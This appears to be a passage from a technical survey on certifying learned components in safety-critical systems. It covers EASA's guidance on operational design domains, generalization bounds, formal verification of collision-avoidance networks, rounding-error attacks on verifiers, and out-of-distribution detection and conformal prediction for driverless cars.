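Engineers usually draw software development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side from tests of the code to tests of the whole system. EASA adds a second V for learned components, which turns the drawing into a W. Training takes up the first V, and building the trained model into the aircraft takes up the second. For a landing aid that finds the runway in a camera image, the steps would be roughly these:

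1. Engineers write requirements for the learned component, including its ODD and the quality of its data.
2. They collect and label images, then divide them into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
3. They choose a type of model, train it, and compare versions on the validation set.
4. They measure the chosen model's performance on the test set.
5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and repeat the test, since conversion can change its answers.
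6. They connect it to the camera and the other equipment and test it against the original requirements.

EASA also asks for a review of whether the data and the tests covered everything they were supposed to cover.

In safety-related uses, the test set must not share any data points with the other two sets. If a poor result in step 4 leads developers to change the data or the training settings, they may need a new test set, because they have used the old one to improve the model. EASA also does not currently accept systems that keep learning during operation, so the model must stay fixed in service.

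### A domain for the system and a domain for the model

EASA's concept paper defines two sets of operating conditions. The operational domain (OD) covers the whole system and includes conditions such as the visibility in which a landing aid may operate. The operational design domain (ODD) covers the learned component in finer detail. For a camera model, it might add brightness, contrast and the blur caused by vibration.

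The ranges in the ODD don't have to match those in the OD. If the model does badly in light fog, developers can leave fog out of its ODD, and the rest of the system then has to handle fog without the model. Occasionally they may make a range wider in the ODD than in the OD, because training on more varied data can improve the model. They can also revise the ODD during training and stop when the model performs well enough.

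An ODD revised in this way partly describes what the model can do, which is close to what Ryan and McDermid wanted. But it still contains only conditions that somebody named. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that EASA gives "only limited guidance" on how to get from assumptions about the whole system to evidence about the learned part.

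In 2023, Kaakai and colleagues proposed a data-centric operational design domain (ODD) for aeronautical products. They start with the parameters of the data that reach the model, rather than the traffic scenarios carmakers tend to use, and then sort the data the model could receive in operation into categories. Engineers can use these categories to decide which data the model must handle and which the surrounding system must catch.

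EASA's concept paper lists similar categories. The table gives the usual engineering meaning of each term, with an example for the landing aid.

| Category | Usual meaning | Example | What EASA asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge case | One condition has a rare or extreme value | Very low sun | Identify it and test the model's stability |
| Corner case | Several conditions have rare or extreme values at once | Very low sun, a wet runway and strong vibration | The same, and define which combinations are impossible |
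| Outlier | A value lies outside the expected range | An image darker than the ODD allows | Define, detect and manage it |
| Inlier | A wrong value looks normal | An altitude of 3,000 metres recorded as 3,000 feet | Detect and remove it |
| Novelty | The data did not prepare the model for this kind of input | An unfamiliar pattern of runway lights | Detect and manage it |

Engineers can find edge cases, corner cases and outliers by comparing recorded conditions with the operational design domain (ODD). This comparison can miss novelties, the category that most closely describes inputs that are within the ODD but new to the model.

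### Complete data and representative data

EASA wants data to be both complete and representative. Data are complete if they reach every part of the operational design domain (ODD), and representative if they follow the frequencies expected in operation. Under objective DM-08, the final review of the data includes "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set".

These aims conflict when the number of images is limited. Suppose the developers of the landing aid can collect 10,000 test images and divide the ODD into 100 boxes, one of which contains the foggy landings that make up 0.1 percent of operations. A representative test set has about 10 images of fog, too few to judge how well the model performs in fog. A set with 100 images in every box allows a rough estimate, but it makes fog ten times too common. The developers can correct the overall error rate by weighting each box by its true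 frequency, if they know it. EASA says reliable information about such frequencies is one of the main things developers lack.

EASA suggests several tests of completeness, including counting the data points in each box. Stefani and colleagues did this and found that their existing simulations reached about 3 percent of the VerticalCAS grid. EASA also suggests compressing the data to two or three dimensions, plotting them and looking for empty areas. This is quick, but if the axes mostly reflect brightness and distance, the plot may not show that wet runways are missing.

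Developers can check representativeness with standard statistical tests that compare the spread of altitudes or times of day in their data with the spread they expect in operation. EASA warns that this may be too shallow for images, since "it is impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds on images". It also describes a function that would estimate the probability that a dataset comes from the expected distribution. To check that function, someone has to choose examples of data from outside the distribution as well as inside it.

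Under Objective LM-16, which covers testing of the trained model, EASA expects the tests to include "a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". This resembles the pairwise testing that works well for conventional software, and it requires far fewer tests than covering every combination of parameter values. In the full VerticalCAS grid, about 6,000 well-chosen tests could cover every pair of bins, but they would cover only about 0.01 percent of the 55 million combinations.

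EASA also wants developers to verify that the model is stable across the whole ODD, meaning that ordinary disturbances such as sensor noise should not disrupt its outputs. Mathematical proof could provide stronger evidence than sampling. EASA and Collins Aerospace examined such methods in a 2023 project called ForMuLA, using a network that predicts how long a bearing will last. In its 2024 paper, EASA describes proof as promising for robustness in adverse conditions, but so far limited to small regions around particular inputs.

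### What a generalization bound promises

Objective LM-04 reads: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." A generalization bound is a guarantee, at a stated level of confidence, that a model's average error in operation will be within a stated amount of the error its developers measured.

One kind of bound starts from the error on the training data. EASA gives this example:

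gap < √( (d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the bound does not hold. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can fit however those inputs are labelled yes or no. A more flexible family can memorise more, so its bound is looser.

With 10 million training images and a δ of 5 percent, the gap is less than 3.1 percentage points if d is 1,000. If d is a million, which is modest for a modern network, the formula gives 55 points, so a model with no training errors could still be wrong more than half the time. Lowering that bound to 1 point would take about 124 billion images. EASA concludes that these bounds are often too loose for large networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of training data.

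A separate test set gives a much better bound. If a model gets a certain share of n independent test cases wrong, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this share is far from the true average error:

P( |measured error − true error| ≥ t ) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

For 95 percent confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for t:

t = √( ln(2/0.05) / 2n )

With 10,000 test cases, the margin t is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the landing aid gets 1 percent of them wrong, its true average error is very probably below 2.4 percent. The formula does not include the size of the network, so the margin is the same for a network with any number of parameters. Halving the margin takes four times as many tests.

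The inequality assumes that the test cases are independent. If the 10,000 images are video frames from 20 landings, and the frames from each landing are nearly alike, the developers have closer to 20 independent tests, and the margin grows to about 30 points. The inequality also assumes that the developers did not use the test images to choose the model.

The guarantee holds only if inputs in operation follow the same distribution as the tests. If some kinds of input become up to five times as common in service, a true error of 2.4 percent could rise to 12 percent. A bound on the average error also only loosely limits the error in any one condition. With 100 images in each box of the ODD, the margin for a single box is about 13.6 percentage points.

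### Test sets and aviation's safety targets

Regulators generally expect a failure that could destroy a large airliner to occur less than once per billion flight hours. A margin of 1.4 percentage points is far too wide to verify such a rate, and shrinking it to one in a billion would take about 1.8 × 10^18 tests.

If a model makes no mistakes in testing, its developers can calculate a tighter bound on its error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance that the model passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. For that chance to be at least 5 percent, p can be no more than about 3/n. So 10,000 tests without an error support a claim of fewer than 3 errors in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. If the landing aid makes one critical decision per flight hour and nothing else would catch its mistakes, the developers would need 3 million error-free tests to support an error rate of one in a million,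 and 3 billion to support one in a billion. Butler and Finelli described this problem for all software.

Developers can add other safeguards, such as an independent check. If the check catches 999 of every 1,000 mistakes, the model needs an error rate of only one in a million. This calculation fails if the check and the model tend to make mistakes on the same images.

### Trying the methods on real systems

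EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, to find out whether developers could meet these objectives in practice. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out and published their results in May 2024. *MLEAP*, by Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, summarises work on three systems. The first transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions, with a target word error rate of 10 percent. The second looks for dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95 percent. The third is a network that reproduces the tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

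The first two targets are far from one in a billion, though the damage detector is meant to help human inspectors. Belkacem and colleagues also ask how the errors in the remaining 5 percent of cases are distributed. A detector that misses one in twenty dents at random is less worrying than one that misses all dents of a particular shape.

The project identified more than 15 factors that affect completeness and representativeness, and drew on more than 80 references. No tool the researchers tested could isolate the effect of even a few of these factors. All the methods "remain fuzzy in the information they provide", and developers need rigorous expert analysis to interpret the results. The methods gave some useful information about images and tables of numbers, but not about numerical representations of speech. Belkacem and colleagues still found the results encouraging, provided that developers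 combine several methods.

They conclude that developers need both the ODD and the trained model to judge whether a dataset is sufficient. Developers use the ODD to decide what data to collect beforehand, then use the model's mistakes to find what is missing.

Generalization bounds gave precise results for moderately sized networks. For deep networks, the computed bounds were inconclusive, which is consistent with the calculation using a VC dimension of a million. On some measures that researchers use to build bounds, models that generalized worse even scored better. Two attempts to correct for unbalanced training data in the ACAS Xu network did not clearly improve its generalization.

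ACAS Xu is an unusually favourable case because developers can compare the network with every entry in the original tables, which supply the right answers. They still need an argument about the values between entries. Developers of a model that detects wing damage in photographs cannot make this comparison, because no table covers every possible photograph of a damaged wing.

### Where the rules stand

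Because this evidence is weak, EASA is for now keeping learned models out of the most critical roles. Under its 2024 concept paper, EASA will initially accept learned components only if they contain no items at the two most critical assurance levels, A and B, with equivalent limits for air traffic control. Models trained without labels may contain only level D items.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07. EASA says the rules respond to the European Union's AI Act and should maintain aviation's current level of safety. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying organisations would have to define an operational domain for each system and use data that accurately represent it. The proposal also initially limits how critical the systems can be, rules out learning during operation and requires monitoring in service. The European Cockpit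 Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. Applied strictly, that position would exclude most large neural networks, however good their test results.

Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal, which will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation, was also still to come. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper for comment. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems that operate with a person supervising remotely or with nobody present.

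Much of the practical detail will depend on ED-324, an industry standard that SAE International will publish as ARP6983. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. The working group, which Kaakai co-chairs, plans to publish supporting information and worked examples in June 2027.

### How far EASA relies on the envelope

EASA calls a correct and complete operational design domain (ODD) a prerequisite for good data, but does not treat that envelope as sufficient. It also asks for evidence about the data, the training and the finished model. Developers must test the model on inputs from outside the expected distribution, and on adversarial cases that don't come from the requirements. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested asking developers how they would detect data drift and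 unexpected behaviour after deployment.

Much of this evidence still depends on the ODD, since a condition the engineers leave out of it, such as the pattern of runway lights, is also missing from their boxes and parameter pairs. EASA asks experts to review the ODD for completeness and developers to reassess it after testing, which should catch some omissions. The draft third issue apparently gives the envelope a larger role in the argument. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft, EASA describes the OD and ODD as a "proxy" for tracing behaviour to requirements. They are a poor substitute for such a trace in explaining why the software gave an answer, because the ODD shows only that the answer came under permitted conditions.

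The ban on levels A and B depends less on a complete ODD than the other safeguards do, because it limits the harm a wrong answer can do even if nobody foresaw the input. The draft may weaken this safeguard. According to the same blog post, a system shown to make flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, except where a failure would be catastrophic. The 2024 paper allowed no such reduction for learned components. If EASA keeps its ban and adopts this change, a learned model might be allowed at level C to do a job that now requires level B.

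## Proving a network correct over its whole input range

A computer can sometimes prove that a learned model meets a requirement on every input its operating envelope allows. For that requirement, it doesn't matter which inputs are new to the model. Retrained copies might disagree about some of them, but the proof covers the copy that will run. Such a proof is the strongest counterexample to the claim that an envelope can't provide assurance about a learned model. The method works best when the model has few input variables and someone can write the requirement as a formula.

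### How a proof covers infinitely many inputs

Most of these proofs concern networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that turn a negative result into zero. Such a network follows one linear formula as long as the same neurons stay on, and a solver can exploit this.

Take a network with one input x, between 0 and 2, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose y must never exceed 1.5. Nobody can test every x, but a solver can pass the whole interval through the network at once. If x is between 0 and 2, then h₁ is between 0 and 2 and h₂ is between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because it combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, and no single x produces both. Splitting the interval tightens it:

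| x | h₁ | h₂ | y is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 |

Three small calculations have proved the requirement for every x. The solver could also split on whether the second neuron is on. When it is off, y = x, which is at most 1. When it is on, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. This method gives the exact maximum, which is 1.

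With several inputs, the interval becomes a box with one range for each input. The proof is difficult because the number of on-off patterns can double with every added neuron.

### The ACAS Xu networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to 45 prototype networks for the drone system ACAS Xu. The networks take up less than 3 megabytes, compared with more than 2 gigabytes for the table they reproduce. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

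Each network has 300 ReLUs, which allow about 2 × 10^90 on-off patterns. The Reluplex solver avoids checking nearly all of them. It searches for an input that would break the requirement, temporarily allowing some neurons to have inconsistent values and repairing them one at a time. It splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10 percent of the neurons was often enough for the bounds to determine the state of the rest. If the search rules out every case, the requirement holds.

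Reluplex checked ten requirements, some on a single network and others on most or all of the networks, for a total of 171 checks. It proved that the requirement held in 130, found a violation in 36 and ran out of time on 5. In about eight hours altogether, it proved for 42 networks that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching.

One violation was a real fault. When the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the network should either repeat that advice or give "clear of conflict". After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input on which the network did neither. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers said retraining would address it.

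The other 35 violations concerned a rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable, because they are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The rule was too strict, and a solver cannot detect whether a rule is too strict or too lax.

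### From correct advice to safe flight

Rules about single pieces of advice don't guarantee that two aircraft will miss each other. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, went further by including the motion of the aircraft. They used VerticalCAS, the system whose test coverage Stefani and colleagues measured. Their version has nine small networks, one for each kind of previous advice, with three inputs each. The proof has four steps:

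1. Divide the whole range of altitude difference, vertical speed and time to closest approach into 653,600 boxes.
2. For each box and network, have a solver find every piece of advice the network might give anywhere inside the box. This took 52.5 million queries and about five and a half hours of processor time.
3. For each possible piece of advice, work out which boxes the aircraft could be in one second later.
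4. Repeat until a near collision becomes reachable or the set of reachable boxes stops changing.

No near collision was reachable. When the aircraft lost horizontal separation, they were at least 390 feet apart vertically. The set of reachable states stopped changing 29 seconds later, so the guarantee holds for all later times. The networks gave the same advice as the original table only 94.9 percent of the time, but under the proof's assumptions, none of the differences can cause a near collision.

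The proof relies on quite restrictive assumptions: the other aircraft flies level, and the pilot follows the advice with an acceleration close to a set value. The proof still held when the acceleration could vary by 5 feet per second squared in either direction, but it failed at 6. When the pilot could respond up to three seconds late, near collisions became possible because the system kept reversing its advice. Preventing a second reversal restored the guarantee.

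A similar system that advises turns needed 14.8 billion queries. Julian and Kochenderfer proved it safe for one pair of speeds, with the other aircraft slightly slower. They could not prove it safe when the speeds were equal or when position measurements could be wrong by 5 percent. The method overestimates where the aircraft can go, so a failed proof doesn't show that the system is dangerous.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) argues that such overestimates stop earlier methods from proving permanent safety for every state where a controller could still avoid a collision. Its own method, also applied to vertical collision avoidance, can analyse the network and the aircraft's motion separately.

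### What current tools can prove

Researchers compare their solvers in an annual competition. The 2025 edition had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition had 11 teams and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table gives results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN.

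| Problem set | Inputs | Parameters | Inputs each problem covers | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | Stated parts of the range, or all of it | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | The whole range | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 400 to 800 | 60,000 to 262,000 | Mostly changes to known readings | 45 | 17 | 0 |
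| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to known images | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ImageNet photographs | 150,528 | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels of known images | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes to known images | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Three tools settled every ACAS Xu problem within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. One problem, which covers a network's entire input range, is to determine whether the network ever advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. Reluplex ran out of time on that problem in 2017.

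The solvers have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. Vibecheck, the runner-up, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. A solver can reduce this risk by outputting a proof that a separate program can check, and the organisers hope to require this eventually.

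### The missing formula for a photograph

The ACAS Xu requirements are written as inequalities, such as a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet. Nobody can write a similar formula over millions of pixel values that is true exactly when an image contains a pedestrian. Without such a formula, a solver can't check whether the network detects every pedestrian.

Researchers therefore usually prove a weaker property called local robustness, which Le and Cao tested in their digit networks. A network is locally robust around a known image if no change to the image's pixel values within a set limit can alter the network's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a solver has proved local robustness.

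One of the competition's CIFAR-10 networks classifies 57.2 percent of unaltered photographs correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.5 percent for changes of up to 8 grey levels in 255. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison did much better on both unaltered and attacked images, but its score under attack covers only the attacks that were tried, whereas certified accuracy holds against every attack within the limit. At present, developers who want a proof have to accept a much less accurate network.

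Even a perfect certified score would cover only images very close to the ones in the test set. Another set of problems in the competition concerns a camera moving through a room, and Ladner and colleagues give the example of a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot at walking pace covers that distance in about a hundred-thousandth of a second. A new photograph of a street will usually lie far outside every region the proofs cover, so local proofs leave most of a camera model's input range unchecked.

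An image generator can supply part of the missing formula. In one set of competition problems, a generator draws the view of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for its distance and four for the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. Because the true distance is an input, a solver can check the estimate against it. The competition's winner settled 20 of the 21 problems, proving 8 and finding violations in 12, though each problem covered only small ranges of the five numbers. The proofs also cover only pictures the generator can draw, so they don't cover a pickup being towed backwards if the generator never draws one.

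### Rounding errors

Solvers usually reason about exact real numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 from that result gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Two programs that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore get slightly different outputs from the same network.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to defeat a solver that is supposed to give exact answers. They darkened an image until the solver could only just prove that no permitted change would alter the network's answer. They then applied the permitted change that came closest to altering the answer, and randomly adjusted the resulting image's pixels by up to two ten-millionths of the brightness range until rounding errors changed the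 answer. They found such images for several standard ways of running the network on CPUs and GPUs.

The starting images were artificially darkened, so this attack alone doesn't show that proofs about real photographs fail. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), however, reports failures inside the certified neighbourhoods of unaltered test images. Both attacks search deliberately for failures, and rounding would rarely change an answer by chance, but a proof is supposed to hold even against someone searching for exceptions. Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged that they could not guarantee Reluplex's results because of its own rounding.

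Engineers can fix the rounding problem more easily than they can find a formula for pedestrians. Jia and Rinard recommend including the rounding in the proof, or using networks that compute with whole numbers. A developer could also prove that the right answer's score always exceeds the others by more than the largest possible rounding error. That requires a proven limit on the error for the program and chip that will run the network, and a new check if either changes.

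### When an envelope is enough

An operating envelope can give full assurance that a learned model meets a requirement under these conditions:

1. The envelope sets a range for every number the model receives.
2. Someone can write the requirement as a formula, and the formula captures what safety needs.
3. A sound solver proves it for the whole range, allowing for rounding.
4. Separate evidence shows that the sensors and the outside world stay within the limits the proof assumes.

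The first condition explains why VerticalCAS differs from a camera model. A camera model's envelope restricts only a short description v(x) of each image x. The VerticalCAS envelope restricts the altitude difference, vertical speed and time, which are the network's own inputs. So v(x) is x, and the network can't respond to anything the envelope leaves out.

An envelope usually covers the fourth condition. Engineers can measure how fast pilots respond and how accurate a sensor is, then compare the results with the assumptions, as the Ariane 5 team could have done with the new trajectory. If another aircraft climbs when the proof assumed level flight, the guarantee no longer applies, even though the network hasn't changed.

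Some parts of a driverless car could meet all four conditions. A small network that sets the braking force from the distance and speed of an obstacle has few inputs and a requirement that engineers can write down. But those two inputs come from the perception system, so if the camera model misses a pedestrian, the braking network will not stop the car for them, even if it has been proved correct.

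## Detecting unfamiliar inputs during operation

Nobody can yet prove that a camera model is correct for all its possible inputs, so the car could instead try to detect unfamiliar ones on the road and then slow down, stop or request help. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a survey by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), gives the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain (ODD), while a rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not have learned that sign from a handful of training pictures. Only a run-time novelty monitor could detect the rare European sign.

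### How a detector scores an input

A novelty detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The simplest score comes from the model's own confidence. A classifier computes a number z_k for each possible answer k and converts these numbers into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

One kind of detector flags an input if the classifier's highest class probability is low. But the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the input is, so the classifier can't output "none of these". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained only on cars and trucks, which may confidently label a dog "truck" if the dog has the features that separate trucks from cars. The detector can also flag a familiar input because it is ambiguous, such as a distant vehicle that could be a car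 or a truck.

Other detectors measure how far an input's embedding, the network's internal description of it, lies from those of the training data. They often divide the difference in each direction by the usual spread in that direction. These detectors can miss unfamiliar inputs because a network learns only the features its task requires. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used this kind of distance to detect dogs. A random dog picture got a higher novelty score than a random picture of a familiar class only 53.7 percent of the time (a measure called AUROC), while chance would give 50 percent. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes an experiment in which many images of new classes landed among the familiar ones.

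Dietterich recommends using features from models trained on very broad data, and says such models have brought major improvements. Hodge and colleagues cite a study in which CLIP detected, with over 90 percent accuracy, new images that closely resembled familiar ones, but the researchers had to supply the names of the new classes.

A third approach is to train several copies of the model with different seeds and flag inputs on which they disagree. This comes closest to the definition of "new to the model", but a few copies can agree by chance. If 10 percent of all possible copies would classify a lane as closed and the rest as open, five copies will all agree about 59 percent of the time. Copies may also agree because they learned the same shortcut. Hodge and colleagues consider such ensembles inadequate for most safety-critical uses at run time, but useful for checking a model beforehand.

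### False alarms

AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, but a car has to use one. Researchers therefore also report the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95 percent of unfamiliar inputs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) shows that a detector can rank inputs well and still raise many false alarms or react late.

The table gives results for four driving monitors. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) covers anomalies in vehicle data, and *TRIM* (2026) covers problems in 3D object detection. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) looks for collisions in planned paths, and *BATON* (2026) predicts when a human driver will take over.

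| Target | Share caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies in vehicle data | 95% | 52.8% of normal data |
| Anomalies in vehicle data | 23.4% | 1% of normal data |
| Problems in 3D object detection | 95% | 75.9% |
| Problems in 3D object detection | 50% | 23.9% |
| Collisions in planned paths | 34 to 54% | One every 2 minutes |
| Driver takeovers | 28% | One an hour |

Even a much better detector would struggle, because new inputs are rare. Suppose a camera records 10 million frames, 100 of which are new to the model. A detector that catches 95 percent of new frames and wrongly flags 5 percent of familiar ones gives

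- 0.95 × 100 = 95 true alarms
- 0.05 × 9,999,900 ≈ 500,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 5,300 is real. At ten frames a second, the car would raise a false alarm every two seconds for almost 12 days. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one familiar frame in 105,000.

Showing that a detector has a very low false-alarm rate takes a lot of testing. The monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6 percent. Supporting a rate of one in 105,000 would take about 316,000 independent tests without a false alarm.

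How much a false alarm matters depends on what the car does next. Braking suddenly on a clear freeway is dangerous, but saving a frame for engineers to look at later does very little harm. In the example above, new frames are 19 times as common among the flagged frames as in the whole recording, so the same detector could be very useful for finding training data.

True alarms can be unhelpful too. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling may be new to its model, but the colour does not affect whether the robot will hit anything. They criticise researchers who treat "unfamiliar" and "unsafe" as the same thing.

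### Persistence and other sensors

An unfamiliar object usually stays in view for many frames, so the car can wait for several alarms in a row. But whatever causes a false alarm in one frame is often still there in the next, so waiting removes fewer false alarms than it would if they were independent. If they were, a run of five would start at only about 3 in 10 million frames. *TRIM* reports that, at the threshold that catches 95 percent of the problems, using eight frames instead of one lowered the false-alarm rate only from 82.6 to 77.4 percent.

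Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) got a larger improvement in *LSRE* with a monitor for situations involving emergency vehicles, construction zones and school buses in simulated driving. Their filter starts a warning when a safety score falls below a low threshold and ends it only when the score rises above a higher one. This cut false alarms from 8.29 to 0.98 percent of frames, which is still about six frames a minute at ten frames a second. Waiting also delays the warning, and a car at 30 metres per second (about 67 mph) travels 15 metres in half a second.

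A second sensor can help in the same way. Suppose the car reacts only when monitors on both the camera and the lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, raise an alarm. If each monitor has the error rates above and they err independently, false alarms fall from 500,000 to about 25,000, and the share of new frames caught falls from 95 to 90 percent.

### What a detector can learn from familiar data

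Developers train a detector mostly on familiar inputs, since they don't have the inputs that nobody anticipated. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied what such training can achieve. If a share α of the inputs in operation is new, the detector's overall error is

R = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out

where R_in is its error on familiar inputs and R_out is its error on new ones. Detection is learnable if some training method gets ever closer to the lowest possible R as the number of familiar examples grows, whatever the new inputs turn out to be.

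Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable if the new inputs can follow any distribution. For example, suppose familiar readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If new readings fall between 1 and 2, the best detector flags everything above 1. If new readings are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 and outnumber the familiar ones, the best detector flags everything above 0.5. The training data are the same in both cases, so no training method can find the best boundary in both.

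Even if new and familiar inputs never overlap, detection with a standard type of network is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that this is little help in practice. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends these limits to detection measured by AUROC.

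The theory also includes cases where detection can work, such as when new images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that detection is possible if every new input lies more than some fixed distance from all familiar ones. The detector can then accept an input only if it lies within that distance of a training example. This works for detecting sensor faults that produce wildly different images, but much less well for detecting closed lanes, because a few distant cones change very little of the image. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

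### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds for any model, however it was trained. Instead of one answer, the model gives a set of possible answers. For the lane model, the steps are:

1. Set aside 999 labelled images that played no part in training.
2. Score each image by how badly the model's output fits the correct label, for example 1 minus the probability it gave that label.
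3. Sort the scores and take the 950th smallest, q.
4. For a new image, include every label whose score is at most q.

If the new image comes from the same source as the 999 images, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. At least 95 percent of the time, that score is therefore at or below q, which puts the correct label in the set. If the set contains both "open" and "closed", the car can slow down.

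The guarantee holds only on average across images, like a bound on average error from a test set. If lane closures are rare, the prediction sets could omit the right answer for every image of a closed lane. The guarantee also weakens if some kinds of image become more common, and it does not apply to kinds that were absent from the original source.

Engineers can use the same method to set a novelty detector's threshold so that it flags at most 5 percent of familiar inputs on average. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch.

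### How a car can tell that it has left its ODD

A car can check the time with a clock and its location with satellite navigation and a map, but it usually has to interpret sensor data to tell whether a lane is closed or a road is flooded. Suppose a company adds "no closed lanes" to the car's ODD, and the car fails to recognise 2 percent of closures. At those closures, the car will not detect that it has left its ODD, so it will keep driving.

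Research on monitors has the same circularity. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) tests a monitor for perception errors on the assumption that a separate monitor already detects when the car leaves its operational design domain (ODD). But Hodge and colleagues assign that task to novelty detection, which itself depends on perception.

A road authority's list of planned closures or a flood warning can alert a car to conditions its model might not recognize, because neither depends on the car's camera. Waymo added controls that use both kinds of information after its cars entered closed lanes and a flooded road. These controls don't help when a crew closes a lane without telling anyone.

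### Limiting the harm from an error

Since a car won't notice every new input, engineers also need to limit the harm an unnoticed error can do. One way is to add a simple checker that can overrule the learned parts. For a car at speed v, with reaction time t and braking deceleration a, the stopping distance is

vt + v² / 2a

The checker brakes whenever the car's stopping distance reaches the free distance ahead, as measured by lidar or radar. At 30 metres per second, with half a second to react and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 90 metres to stop. Engineers can prove such a simple checker correct, and it doesn't need to recognise an obstacle as long as a sensor detects it. However, it won't keep a car out of an empty closed lane.

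Slowing down is a milder response that suits an uncertain alarm. At 15 metres per second, the stopping distance falls to about 26 metres and a crash involves a quarter of the energy. A false alarm then causes only a few seconds' delay, provided the traffic behind can slow down safely too.

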